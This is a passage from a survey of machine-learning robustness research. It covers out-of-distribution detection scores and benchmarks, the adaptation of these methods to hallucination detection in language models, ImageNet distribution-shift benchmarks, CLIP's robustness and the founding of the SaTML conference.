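The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest exponential of a logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The energy score is the natural log of that sum, and the energy is the negative of the score. For example, if a classifier with the classes "cat", "lynx" and "truck" gives a picture logits of 10, 9 and 0, the exponentials are about 22,026, 8,103 and 1, which sum to 30,130. The MSP is 22,026/30,130 ≈ 0.73 and the energy score is ln 30,130 ≈ 10.31. For another picture, with logits of 3, 0 and 0, the exponentials sum to about 22.09, so the MSP is about 0.91 and the energy score is about 3.09. The second picture therefore ranks as more familiar than the first by MSP but less familiar by energy score.

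The two scores rank the pictures differently because the maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the gaps between logits. Adding 5 to every logit raises the energy score by 5 and leaves the MSP unchanged. The first picture strongly resembles both a cat and a lynx, so it probably shows a familiar animal that the classifier may mislabel. The second only weakly resembles anything. Flagging the first picture helps an engineer catch likely mistakes, but finding new kinds of object requires flagging the second. Researchers have often used the same scores for both purposes.

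Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, changes the training instead. The engineer adds a collection of unrelated pictures and trains the network to give them equal probabilities for every class:

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[ℓ(f(x′), uniform)].

Here ℓ is the usual loss, *x* is a normal training picture with label *y*, *x′* is an outlier, and α weights the added term. If the picture with logits (3, 0, 0) were an outlier, its loss would be about 2.09. The loss is lowest, ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when all three logits are equal.

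### OpenOOD and six years of gains

By 2023 researchers had published hundreds of papers on OOD detection, but few of the results were comparable. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023) surveyed more than 100 recent papers from leading conferences and found that they did not use consistent test sets. Some researchers had tuned or trained their detectors on the same OOD images they used for the final test.

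OpenOOD re-ran about 40 methods under one protocol and tuned them on unfamiliar images whose classes did not appear in the test. It divided the test sets into near and far groups. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets contain other everyday objects, while the far sets contain digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes make such a division difficult, so its test sets are grouped by how hard detectors found them. The AUROC figures for some of the main methods are below, in per cent. ReAct caps unusually large feature values, and ASH discards most of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

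| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (2016) | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Mahalanobis distance (2018) | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Outlier exposure (2018) | 94.82 | 96.00 | not tested | not tested |
| Energy (2020) | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| ReAct (2021) | 87.11 | 90.42 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| Nearest neighbours (2022) | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
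| ASH (2022) | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best everywhere. On ImageNet's near sets, ASH beat MSP, the 2016 baseline, by only about 2 points, and on CIFAR-10 it fell almost 13 points behind. The large gains were on ImageNet's far sets, where ASH led MSP by more than 10 points. Most earlier papers had tested on these easier kinds of sets, so their reported improvements could be real and still be weak evidence of progress on harder cases. ASH and ReAct also did much worse on vision transformers than on the older networks they were designed for. Changing the training images helped more. With AugMix, which blends altered copies of each image, ASH reached 82.16% on the near sets.

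Outlier exposure did best where its training outliers resembled the test images. On CIFAR-100, it had the highest score on the near sets, 88.30%, but several methods that used no outliers beat its 81.41% on the far sets.

OpenOOD also ran a harder version of the ImageNet test, in which detectors should accept blurred, stylised and newly collected pictures of the 1,000 classes as familiar. Near-set AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors, and for MSP it fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. A deployed detector would therefore reject many pictures that the classifier might have labelled correctly.

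### What the test sets contain

Some of the errors were in the test sets. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet. They found objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species and 25.6% from Textures. For example, Places had a "hayfield" class although "hay" is an ImageNet class, and some of the striped images in Textures showed zebras, which are also an ImageNet class.

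These leaks penalise better classifiers. In one example, a vision transformer confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road. "Pole" is an ImageNet class, so the transformer was right, but the test counted its confidence as a mistake. A weaker network missed the pole, had low confidence and was scored as correct. With a strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent false positives on Species contained familiar objects. Removing the leaked pictures cut some false-positive rates by more than half.

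The problem also affects OpenOOD, because one of the two sets in its near group for ImageNet is SSB-hard, where Bitterwolf and colleagues found leaked in-distribution objects in 41.6% of pictures. A perfect detector would accept those pictures and could only guess when comparing them with ImageNet pictures, so its AUROC would be about 0.584 × 100 + 0.416 × 50 ≈ 79%. If OpenOOD's copy has the same share of leaks, the near-set scores in the table are closer to the possible maximum than they look.

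Bitterwolf and colleagues responded with NINCO, a set of 5,879 pictures that they checked one by one, and OpenOOD adopted it as the other near set. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built ImageNet-OOD, a larger set of 31,807 pictures from 637 classes. They took the pictures from the same parent collection as ImageNet so that a detector could not succeed by relying on differences between photo sources.

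On this cleaner set, newer detectors gained very little over MSP at finding new classes. They also reacted more strongly to covariate shift than to semantic shift. Zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but lowered the picture's rank by almost 40% under ReAct and another recent score. Other researchers had already found that no modern detector beat MSP at predicting the classifier's mistakes. Yang and colleagues explain that the newer scores improved on older benchmarks by no longer flagging pictures of familiar classes that the classifier got wrong. For example, MSP would flag the picture with logits (10, 9, 0) as a possible mistake, but energy would not.

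### Whether better test sets are enough

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that cleaner data cannot fix methods that rely on a classifier's features or logits, because learning to tell trucks from cars doesn't require a network to learn what distinguishes a dog from either. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

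Their objections to the usual remedies are more specific:

- Outlier exposure cost a CIFAR-10 network more than 10% of its accuracy on covariate shifts, because it had learned to be uncertain about many kinds of picture.
- An extra "anything else" class works only for things like its examples. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters or mice.
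- Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's own weights. This uncertainty shrinks as training data grows, though the number of unfamiliar objects in the world does not.
- Generative models estimate how probable a picture is under the training data, but detection also depends on how probable it is under some other source. When Li and colleagues deliberately made one such model fit the training features less well, its detection improved.

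This is a strong argument that none of these scores measures unfamiliarity itself, but a weaker argument that detection cannot improve. Li and colleagues estimated the best possible performance by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and they call its remaining error irreducible. But a non-linear detector might separate pictures that a linear one cannot. Even by their estimate, this error was only a little over 5% for the largest network they tested on ImageNet-OOD, and most of the remaining shortfall came from not knowing which features mattered. They also accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Yang and colleagues defend new-class detection as a goal in its own right for systems that keep learning after deployment.

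### Detectors that can read

Models that match pictures with text, such as CLIP, gave researchers a way to describe unfamiliar things in words. In OpenOOD's first tests, CLIP was much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier on the far sets, but not clearly better on the near ones. Later methods made more use of the text. NegLabel, which the survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, compares a picture with a very large number of labels from outside the task. If "lynx" is not one of the classes but the picture fits it better than "cat", the detector has evidence that the picture is unfamiliar. Another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), covers methods that ask a language model to supply the outside labels.

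This partly answers Li and colleagues, since training on pictures and captions of nearly everything encourages a model to learn what a dog looks like. Such training also changes the meaning of "out of distribution". CLIP's training data probably included many pictures of lynxes, so a lynx is out of distribution only because it isn't on the list of labels.

Work on images continues in both styles. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still looks for a better score in the logits, and its test sets include NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. *ΔEnergy* (2025) adapts the energy score to image-text models and aims to improve both detection and accuracy on shifted images. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text. *OODBench* (2026) tests how well such models handle unfamiliar data and sorts its test data largely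 automatically. Bitterwolf and colleagues had argued that automatic filtering cannot produce a test set that is both clean and difficult, because the filter would already have to solve the detection problem.

### From unfamiliar pictures to wrong answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, chosen from a fixed vocabulary, so every step is a classification. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, used this to carry two image-classifier scores over to language models. One of them, fDBD, works as follows:

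1. Take the features *z* at the current step and the most likely token.
2. For each of the next *k* most likely tokens, divide the gap between its logit and the top logit by the distance between the two tokens' weight vectors. This estimates how far *z* would have to move for the other token to win.
3. Divide by the distance from *z* to the average training feature, and average over the *k* tokens.
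4. Average over all the steps of the answer, and flag answers with a low result.

Nobody outside the developer can compute the average in step 3 for a language model, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary, which they can calculate from the weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, the model they used most, this point is zero.

On a set of common-sense questions, fDBD distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 69.24%, compared with 66.01% for MSP, the 2016 method, and 63.23% for perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the model that generated it. The gain over MSP was again small. It was larger on one set of algebra problems (76.20% against 66.02%), and with another model MSP did no better than chance. Liu and colleagues report that fDBD's advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

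*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) also adapts an OOD method but describes computing scores from a language model's hidden layers as computationally demanding or even infeasible. Liu and colleagues' figures suggest otherwise for the last hidden layer, where fDBD added less than 1 millisecond to the 32 milliseconds each token already took. The 2025 paper is more convincing when it argues that image researchers can train on one dataset and test on another, whereas a language model has been trained on so much text that no comparable outside dataset exists.

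The measures and scores are therefore the same, but the task has changed from detecting OOD inputs to predicting errors, because Liu and colleagues count any incorrect answer as a hallucination. Hendrycks and Gimpel had paired these two problems in 2016. One of Liu and colleagues' test sets, TruthfulQA, consists of questions about which people hold common misconceptions, and a model can easily get these wrong because the misconceptions appear so often in its training data. The 2025 robustness survey nevertheless places hallucination detection under OOD detection.

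*AP-OOD* (2026) stays closer to the original task. It considers a model trained to summarise news that receives a recipe instead, and it pools information from every token to detect the mismatch, so that the system can tell the user it has no answer. A chatbot that refuses to help with a crime needs a different test, because the request may closely resemble its training data.

The papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language-model research has partly absorbed the field, while work on images continues. The clearest sign is that Litian Liu and Yao Qin, who devised both of the transferred scores for image classifiers, also co-wrote the hallucination paper. Andy Zou, who led the 2023 attack on chatbots, had co-authored a 2022 paper on OOD detection. New detectors for image classifiers were still appearing in late 2025, but without yearly counts it is impossible to say whether that work is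 growing or shrinking. Image detectors built on CLIP belong to the same field but use a better model. Hallucination detection uses the field's tools but is a different problem, and most criticism of OOD test sets does not apply to it, because a wrong answer counts as an error however familiar the question was.

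## Distribution-shift benchmarks

Distribution-shift benchmarks test whether a classifier still gives the right label under covariate shift, when familiar objects look different. OOD detectors instead flag pictures that the classifier should not label. Most of the benchmarks reuse ImageNet's classes, so researchers can test an existing ImageNet classifier without retraining it. For years researchers designed training methods to withstand such shifts, but most of these methods improved robustness only slightly. A model trained on captioned pictures from the web later improved it substantially.

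### What each benchmark changes

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark made by corrupting ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with software. It has 15 types of corruption, including camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths, so every image has 75 corrupted versions. Researchers are supposed to test on these corruptions but never train on them.

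A network's score for one corruption is its total error over the five strengths, divided by AlexNet's total error on the same pictures. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scores 66% on fog, so it makes about two-thirds as many mistakes there as AlexNet. Its average score over all 15 corruptions is 77%. On clean pictures it makes only 55% as many mistakes as AlexNet (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much each corruption raised the error rate, they found no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

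*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested networks on new, unaltered photographs. It repeated the collection of ImageNet's validation set, taking photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and giving paid workers the original labelling instructions. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures. Every network tested lost about 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, and the best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

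Chance could not explain the drop in accuracy, since a sample of 10,000 pictures measures accuracy to within about one percentage point. Years of tuning networks to the old test pictures was also an unlikely cause, because the newest networks, which had been tuned the most, lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate pictures, accuracy returned almost exactly to the original level.

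Other benchmarks differ more visibly from ImageNet. The accuracy figures below are for ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, and come from OpenAI's 2021 *CLIP* paper.

| Test set | What it contains | ResNet-101 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The original validation photographs | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected in the same way | 64.3% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes | 37.7% |
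| ObjectNet | Objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 32.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified | 2.7% |

Some of these sets cover fewer than 1,000 classes, so subtracting their figures from 76.2% only roughly measures the drop. The ImageNet-A score is low because Hendrycks and others kept only the photographs that a very similar network got wrong.

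Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, gathered shifts that arise when people put a model to work. The 23 contributors included staff of a drug-discovery company and an agricultural research institute. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, ran experiments on three of the image sets:

- FMoW-WILDS has satellite pictures from 2002 to 2013 for training and from 2016 to 2018 for testing. The score is the accuracy in whichever region of the world the model does worst.
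- iWildCam-WILDS has animal photographs from automatic cameras. The test cameras stand in places that are absent from the training data, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds.
- Camelyon17-WILDS has small patches of tissue in which the model must detect tumours. The test patches come from a hospital that is absent from the training data and stains its slides differently.

### Plain training against specialized algorithms

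Domain generalization is the problem of training a model on several sources of data, called domains, so that it predicts well on a new one. In the PACS benchmark, the domains are art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Researchers train on three of them and test on the fourth.

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of algorithms for training a classifier on several domains so that it works on a new one. CORAL, for example, pushes the network towards features that have the same averages and covariances in every domain. Invariant risk minimization trains the network to find features for which the same final layer is best in every domain. The simpler alternative, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the pooled images from all the domains.

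Comparing the algorithms fairly is hard because each has settings to choose, such as the weight on its extra loss term. Researchers shouldn't use the hidden domain to choose them, because an engineer facing a new domain has no data from it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that some papers didn't describe how they had chosen their settings, and argued that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete until it comes with a rule for choosing them.

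Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, which runs plain training and eight specialized algorithms on seven datasets under the same rules. For each algorithm and hidden domain, DomainBed tries 20 random combinations of settings and picks one by a stated rule, such as the highest accuracy on held-out pictures from the training domains. They repeated everything three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. They concluded that carefully implemented plain training performs as well as the best algorithms on every dataset.

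Plain training also beat the best published results. It averaged 85.7% on PACS, where the previous record was 84.5%, and 67.5% on Office-Home, another four-domain set, where the record was 65.5%. These margins are weaker evidence than the DomainBed runs, which gave every algorithm the same network and the same pictures. Most earlier work on PACS used a smaller network, ResNet-18, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50 and varied their training pictures with random crops and colour changes. The limit of 20 random trials may still have favoured plain training, which has the fewest settings to tune. Even so, after ten years of work on domain generalization, no method had a clear lead over plain training.

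### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues had noticed something else about ImageNetV2. When they plotted each network's accuracy on the new pictures against its accuracy on the old ones, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

This makes raw accuracy on a shifted test set a misleading measure of robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one network that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher accuracy on the shifted pictures, but it lost 14 points where the first lost 5. They therefore defined effective robustness as the distance above the line,

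ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the accuracy of network *f* on the standard test set, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, and β the line fitted to ordinary networks. ResNet-152, for example, scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet pictures. The line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 ≈ 66.7% on ImageNetV2, and it scored 67.0%. Its effective robustness is about 0.3 points, which is within the sampling error. (Taori and colleagues fit their line after rescaling both axes, so their values differ slightly from this simple version.)

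"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks in 213 settings. Eighty-six of the networks used a technique meant to improve robustness. On newly collected photographs, most of those techniques had an effective robustness near zero, meaning that they added almost no accuracy beyond what the network's accuracy on the standard test set predicted. Success on synthetic corruptions such as blur was at best a weak predictor of success on natural shifts. Many papers had claimed a gain in robustness when the network had become more accurate everywhere.

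Adversarial training did better on one kind of natural shift, the small changes between nearby video frames. Taori and colleagues used short clips whose frames look nearly identical to a person, and scored each network on the worst frame near a chosen one. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points above the line on one such set. But the ResNet-50 versions still averaged 8.5 points lower on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, because adversarial training had lowered their baseline accuracy so much.

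Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it did not always work. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points above the accuracy predicted from its result on the original test set, while one trained on 300 million pictures collected by Google scored 0.23 points below.

Miller and colleagues found the same pattern well beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and compared their accuracy on and off the training distribution. A linear fit accounted for 99.6% of the variation on ImageNetV2 (R² = 0.996) and 98.4% on the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS (R² = 0.984). Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data from the same source moved it along the line and rarely off it. Existing theory only limits the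 difference between a model's accuracies on two datasets to some measure of distance between them, which leaves room for models to scatter widely.

The linear relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy after a shift doesn't always hold. On the tissue patches of Camelyon17-WILDS, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on a new one. The relation was also weak for iWildCam-WILDS models trained from scratch, with an R² of only 0.536, and it failed on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that the more accurate model does worse after the shift. An engineer therefore can't assume that the better model on the old data will be the better one in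 a new hospital. For the benchmarks most researchers used, though, the practical advice was to improve ordinary accuracy and expect accuracy after the shift to improve too.

### Why CLIP changed minds

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the web, each paired with its text. CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of numbers of equal length, and training brings matching pairs closer together than mismatched ones. To classify a picture, a researcher writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the class whose phrase is closest to the picture. CLIP can therefore classify ImageNet pictures without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

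One version of CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet, exactly as much as ResNet-101. The comparison on the shifted sets is therefore unusually clean.

| Test set | CLIP accuracy | Lead over ResNet-101 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.1% | 74.4 |

CLIP's lead on ImageNet-A is inflated because the photographs were chosen because a ResNet misclassified them. Its lead is smallest on ImageNetV2, but still informative because those photographs weren't chosen that way. The linear fit between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy predicts 64.4% on ImageNetV2 for a network with 76.2% on ImageNet. ResNet-101 is 0.1 points below that prediction, and CLIP is 5.7 points above it.

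CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so it was unclear why it succeeded. Many suspected that language was responsible, since a caption carries more information than a label. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kind of pictures in it, the captions, the phrases used for classifying, and the contrastive loss, a training objective that pulls matching pairs together.

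To isolate the effect of captions, they needed images with both captions and ordinary labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images. They trained one network on the images and their text using CLIP's method, and another as an ordinary classifier on the same images and their labels. The two networks had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's pretrained text model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

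They also ran the reverse experiment on 15 million Flickr pictures, where CLIP-style training does produce robustness. They first trained a network on the pictures alone. Then they searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave them labels for 1.7 million pictures, and trained the network on those as an ordinary classifier. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the pictures and captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, although its training used no language model.

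The other candidate explanations also failed. Changing the phrases raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses raises it equally well. Networks trained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses stayed near the line. Earlier experiments had already ruled out training-set size alone, since training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy without moving a network off the line. The remaining explanation was the kind of pictures in the training set. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let a developer collect varied pictures from the web without paying anyone to label them.

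The case is strong, but it rests partly on ruling out other explanations. OpenAI had not released CLIP's training pictures, so Fang and colleagues could not vary them, and the networks they trained on Flickr data had about half of CLIP's accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports their conclusion. CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet pictures typically lost more than half their accuracy on the shifted sets, as ordinary classifiers did. Fine-tuning a robust CLIP model on ImageNet reduced its robustness but did not eliminate it.

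### When the training data contains the test

If a model is robust because it was trained on varied data, the test pictures may no longer be a shift from what it has seen. The web is full of sketches, paintings and blurred photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, and easily found examples resembling the noise, blur, weather and compression effects in ImageNet-C. They also cite work by Mayilvahanan and others showing that test sets defined by artistic style overlap with the same collection.

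ImageNet-Sketch still measures how well a model trained on web-scale data recognises sketches, which is enough for an engineer who needs only that. But such data already includes sketches, so the benchmark is a much weaker test than its name suggests of how the model will handle unfamiliar kinds of images. A milder form of this problem predates web-scale training. According to Li and colleagues, a 2021 study found that some popular data augmentations improved ImageNet-C scores only because they resembled the benchmark's corruptions.

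Exposure in training doesn't guarantee robustness, however. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP models with ordinary ImageNet networks and found that CLIP led on all seven natural shifts but showed no gain in robustness on ImageNet-C, even though its training data included blurred pictures. Overlap with the training data probably explains part of CLIP's advantage, and more of it for sketches and paintings than for noise and blur, but how much is uncertain.

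### A benchmark built to be strange

Li and colleagues, who are mostly based in Tübingen, responded with corruptions so artificial that they should hardly occur on the web. LAION-C applies six of them, at five strengths each, to ImageNet pictures sorted into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair:

- a mosaic of small pictures with matching colours;
- glitches that shift strips of the picture and its colours;
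- bent vertical lines that replace the picture;
- overlapping geometric shapes;
- stickers cut from other pictures;
- a checkerboard of bright and dark squares.

To check that LAION-C's corruptions are less familiar than ImageNet-C's, the LAION-C paper uses a standard distance between image sets, computed from a network's features. LAION-C is about 70 from the LAION collection, and ImageNet-C is about 40. The paper also reports that models do worse on LAION-C, though a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. The scores of nine models trained on two billion web images varied far more on LAION-C than on other distribution-shift datasets, with a standard deviation of about 27 points against 10, which makes LAION-C better at telling strong models apart.

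Li and colleagues trained one large model on the six distortions to check whether the benchmark was hard only because the distortions had destroyed the images. The model's average accuracy across the six rose from about 57% to 88%, and its accuracy on stickers, the hardest, rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. The distorted images therefore still contain enough information for a network to classify most of them. This was a check on the benchmark and not a recommended method, since a model trained on the distortions is no longer being tested on anything new.

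Nineteen students also classified 11,400 pictures in a dark laboratory, seeing each for up to 2.5 seconds. The best model did far better than the best student on stickers, shapes and checkerboards, and about as well on the other three distortions, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been far better than the best networks on distorted pictures. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because it uses the best of 58 models and the best of 19 students, who had little time to look.

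Models that matched people's accuracy did not necessarily make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues measured error consistency, κ, which is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Between students and models it ranged from 0 to 0.4. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pictures by chance, and a κ of 0.4 would raise that to about 81%. The models seem to use different cues from people, probably including the background, and even a model that scores above people may not fail gracefully where a person would.

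### Where the benchmarks are now

Researchers still use the older benchmarks. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A to test a method for detecting an image-text model's errors. The method did best on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C, while ImageNet-A showed the limits of detecting errors using training data that looks so different from the test images.

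*From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) uses ImageNet-C to test methods that adjust an image-text model while it processes unlabelled test images. The best method scored 54.29% at the mildest corruption and 33.36% at the strongest, so ImageNet-C is still hard for a mid-sized model choosing among 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues described ImageNet-C as close to saturated, but they compared the two benchmarks on a version with 16 broad classes, and their models included much larger ones.

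Most of the newer benchmarks test vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. *OODBench* describes the shift these models encounter as covariate shift, and *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) also tests their robustness.

According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, most tests of vision-language models still use everyday photographs and short questions, though in practice the models may be given medical images, charts and screenshots. Robustness tests reuse the older changes of noise, blur, weather and style. They add edits that should change the answer, such as swapping two objects' colours or altering a number in a chart, and models often give the same answer as before. The overview notes that current benchmarks rarely vary the wording of the question systematically. This gap did not arise for ImageNet classifiers, whose only input was the picture.

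Vision-language research has largely absorbed the work on distribution shift. ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 are now routine tests for image-text models, and the main explanation for robustness, varied training data, came from studying one such model, CLIP. Some researchers also turned to language models, including Pang Wei Koh, who co-led WILDS, and Ludwig Schmidt, who co-wrote the papers on ImageNetV2, effective robustness, the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and CLIP's training data. DomainBed and CLIP removed much of the reason to search for special training algorithms, but that doesn't show that fewer people are searching. Without submission counts for the WILDS leaderboards, we also can't tell whether interest in its satellite, wildlife and hospital data lasted. LAION-C suggests that a smaller group still studies robustness to unfamiliar data as a problem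 in its own right.

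## Security conferences and the founding of SaTML

Most of the work described so far appeared at machine-learning conferences, especially NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, or at computer-vision conferences. But attacks on classifiers are also a computer-security problem, and security researchers have their own leading conferences: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Reviewers in the two fields therefore judged papers on the same subject by different standards. In 2022, researchers who had published in both fields announced a new conference, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML).

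### Two kinds of reviewer

Reviewers at machine-learning conferences tend to look for a gain on a shared benchmark, while security reviewers tend to look for a realistic attacker and a real system. If a researcher gets malware past a commercial detector by sending it 100,000 slightly different files, a machine-learning reviewer may be satisfied because the best earlier attack needed 150,000. A security reviewer will probably ask whether the company would have blocked the account after the first hundred, and whether the attacker had an easier way in.

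Security conferences also review papers differently. USENIX's 2023 symposium had three submission deadlines and two rounds of double-blind review (USENIX, 2023). S&P received 1,147 submissions over three deadlines that year, of which reviewers accepted 196 (17%) and asked for major revisions to another 141 (IEEE, 2023). ICLR accepted 2,260 papers in 2024, more than eleven times as many as S&P had in 2023.

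Machine learning and security conferences differed more in which questions they rewarded than in how well they checked the answers, and neither reliably caught bad evaluations. The seven defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had all passed review at ICLR. The defence that Carlini broke by changing one character had appeared at a leading security conference. S&P also published defensive distillation, one of the first well-known defences for image networks, in 2016, and Carlini and Wagner presented an attack that defeated it at the same conference a year later.

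Researchers who wanted reviewers with expertise in both security and machine learning mostly had to submit to workshops. The ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, held alongside CCS, reached its 18th edition in 2025, and IEEE's Deep Learning Security workshop reached its sixth in 2023. A workshop paper usually counts for less than a conference paper when a researcher applies for a job.

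### A conference between the two

Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto announced SaTML on 20 May 2022 and chaired its first programme committee with Patrick McDaniel. The two had worked together on early attacks on neural networks and on defensive distillation. Papernot wrote that the conference would study vulnerabilities inherent to machine-learning systems, explore their robustness, and help to form a "unified, coherent scientific community" (Papernot (2022), in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*). ChatGPT came out six months later, so the founders were not reacting to it. After the second edition, Papernot told Wyllie that the community that had gathered at workshops and other conferences now had "its own home" (Wyllie (2024), in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*).

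SaTML's review rules combine customs from security and machine-learning conferences. IEEE's call for the first edition followed security practice by allowing major revisions and by letting reviewers accept a paper on condition that a "shepherd", a reviewer who follows the authors' changes, approved the final version. By the 2025 edition, IEEE also scheduled two weeks for authors and reviewers to discuss a paper and revise it together, which is closer to ICLR's practice. Besides research papers, the conference takes position papers and "systematization of knowledge" papers, a security format that organizes a subfield's scattered results.

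| Edition | Dates | Place | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8–10 February 2023 | Raleigh, North Carolina | 40 |
| 2nd | 9–11 April 2024 | Toronto | 34 |
| 3rd | 9–11 April 2025 | Copenhagen | roughly 47 to 58 (estimate) |
| 4th | 23–25 March 2026 | Munich | up to 123 |

The 2025 figure is an estimate from the length of the proceedings. According to its publisher's listing, *2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML 2025)* (2025) runs to 1,026 pages, and papers averaged about 18 pages in 2023 and 22 in 2024. The 2026 figure comes from SaTML's *Program*, in which the posters for accepted submissions are numbered from 1 to 123. If every number belongs to a paper, the number of papers more than tripled in two years. But the programme lists 21 talks on the opening day, and three days at that rate would fit only about 63, so either about half the papers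 had no talk or the numbering has gaps.

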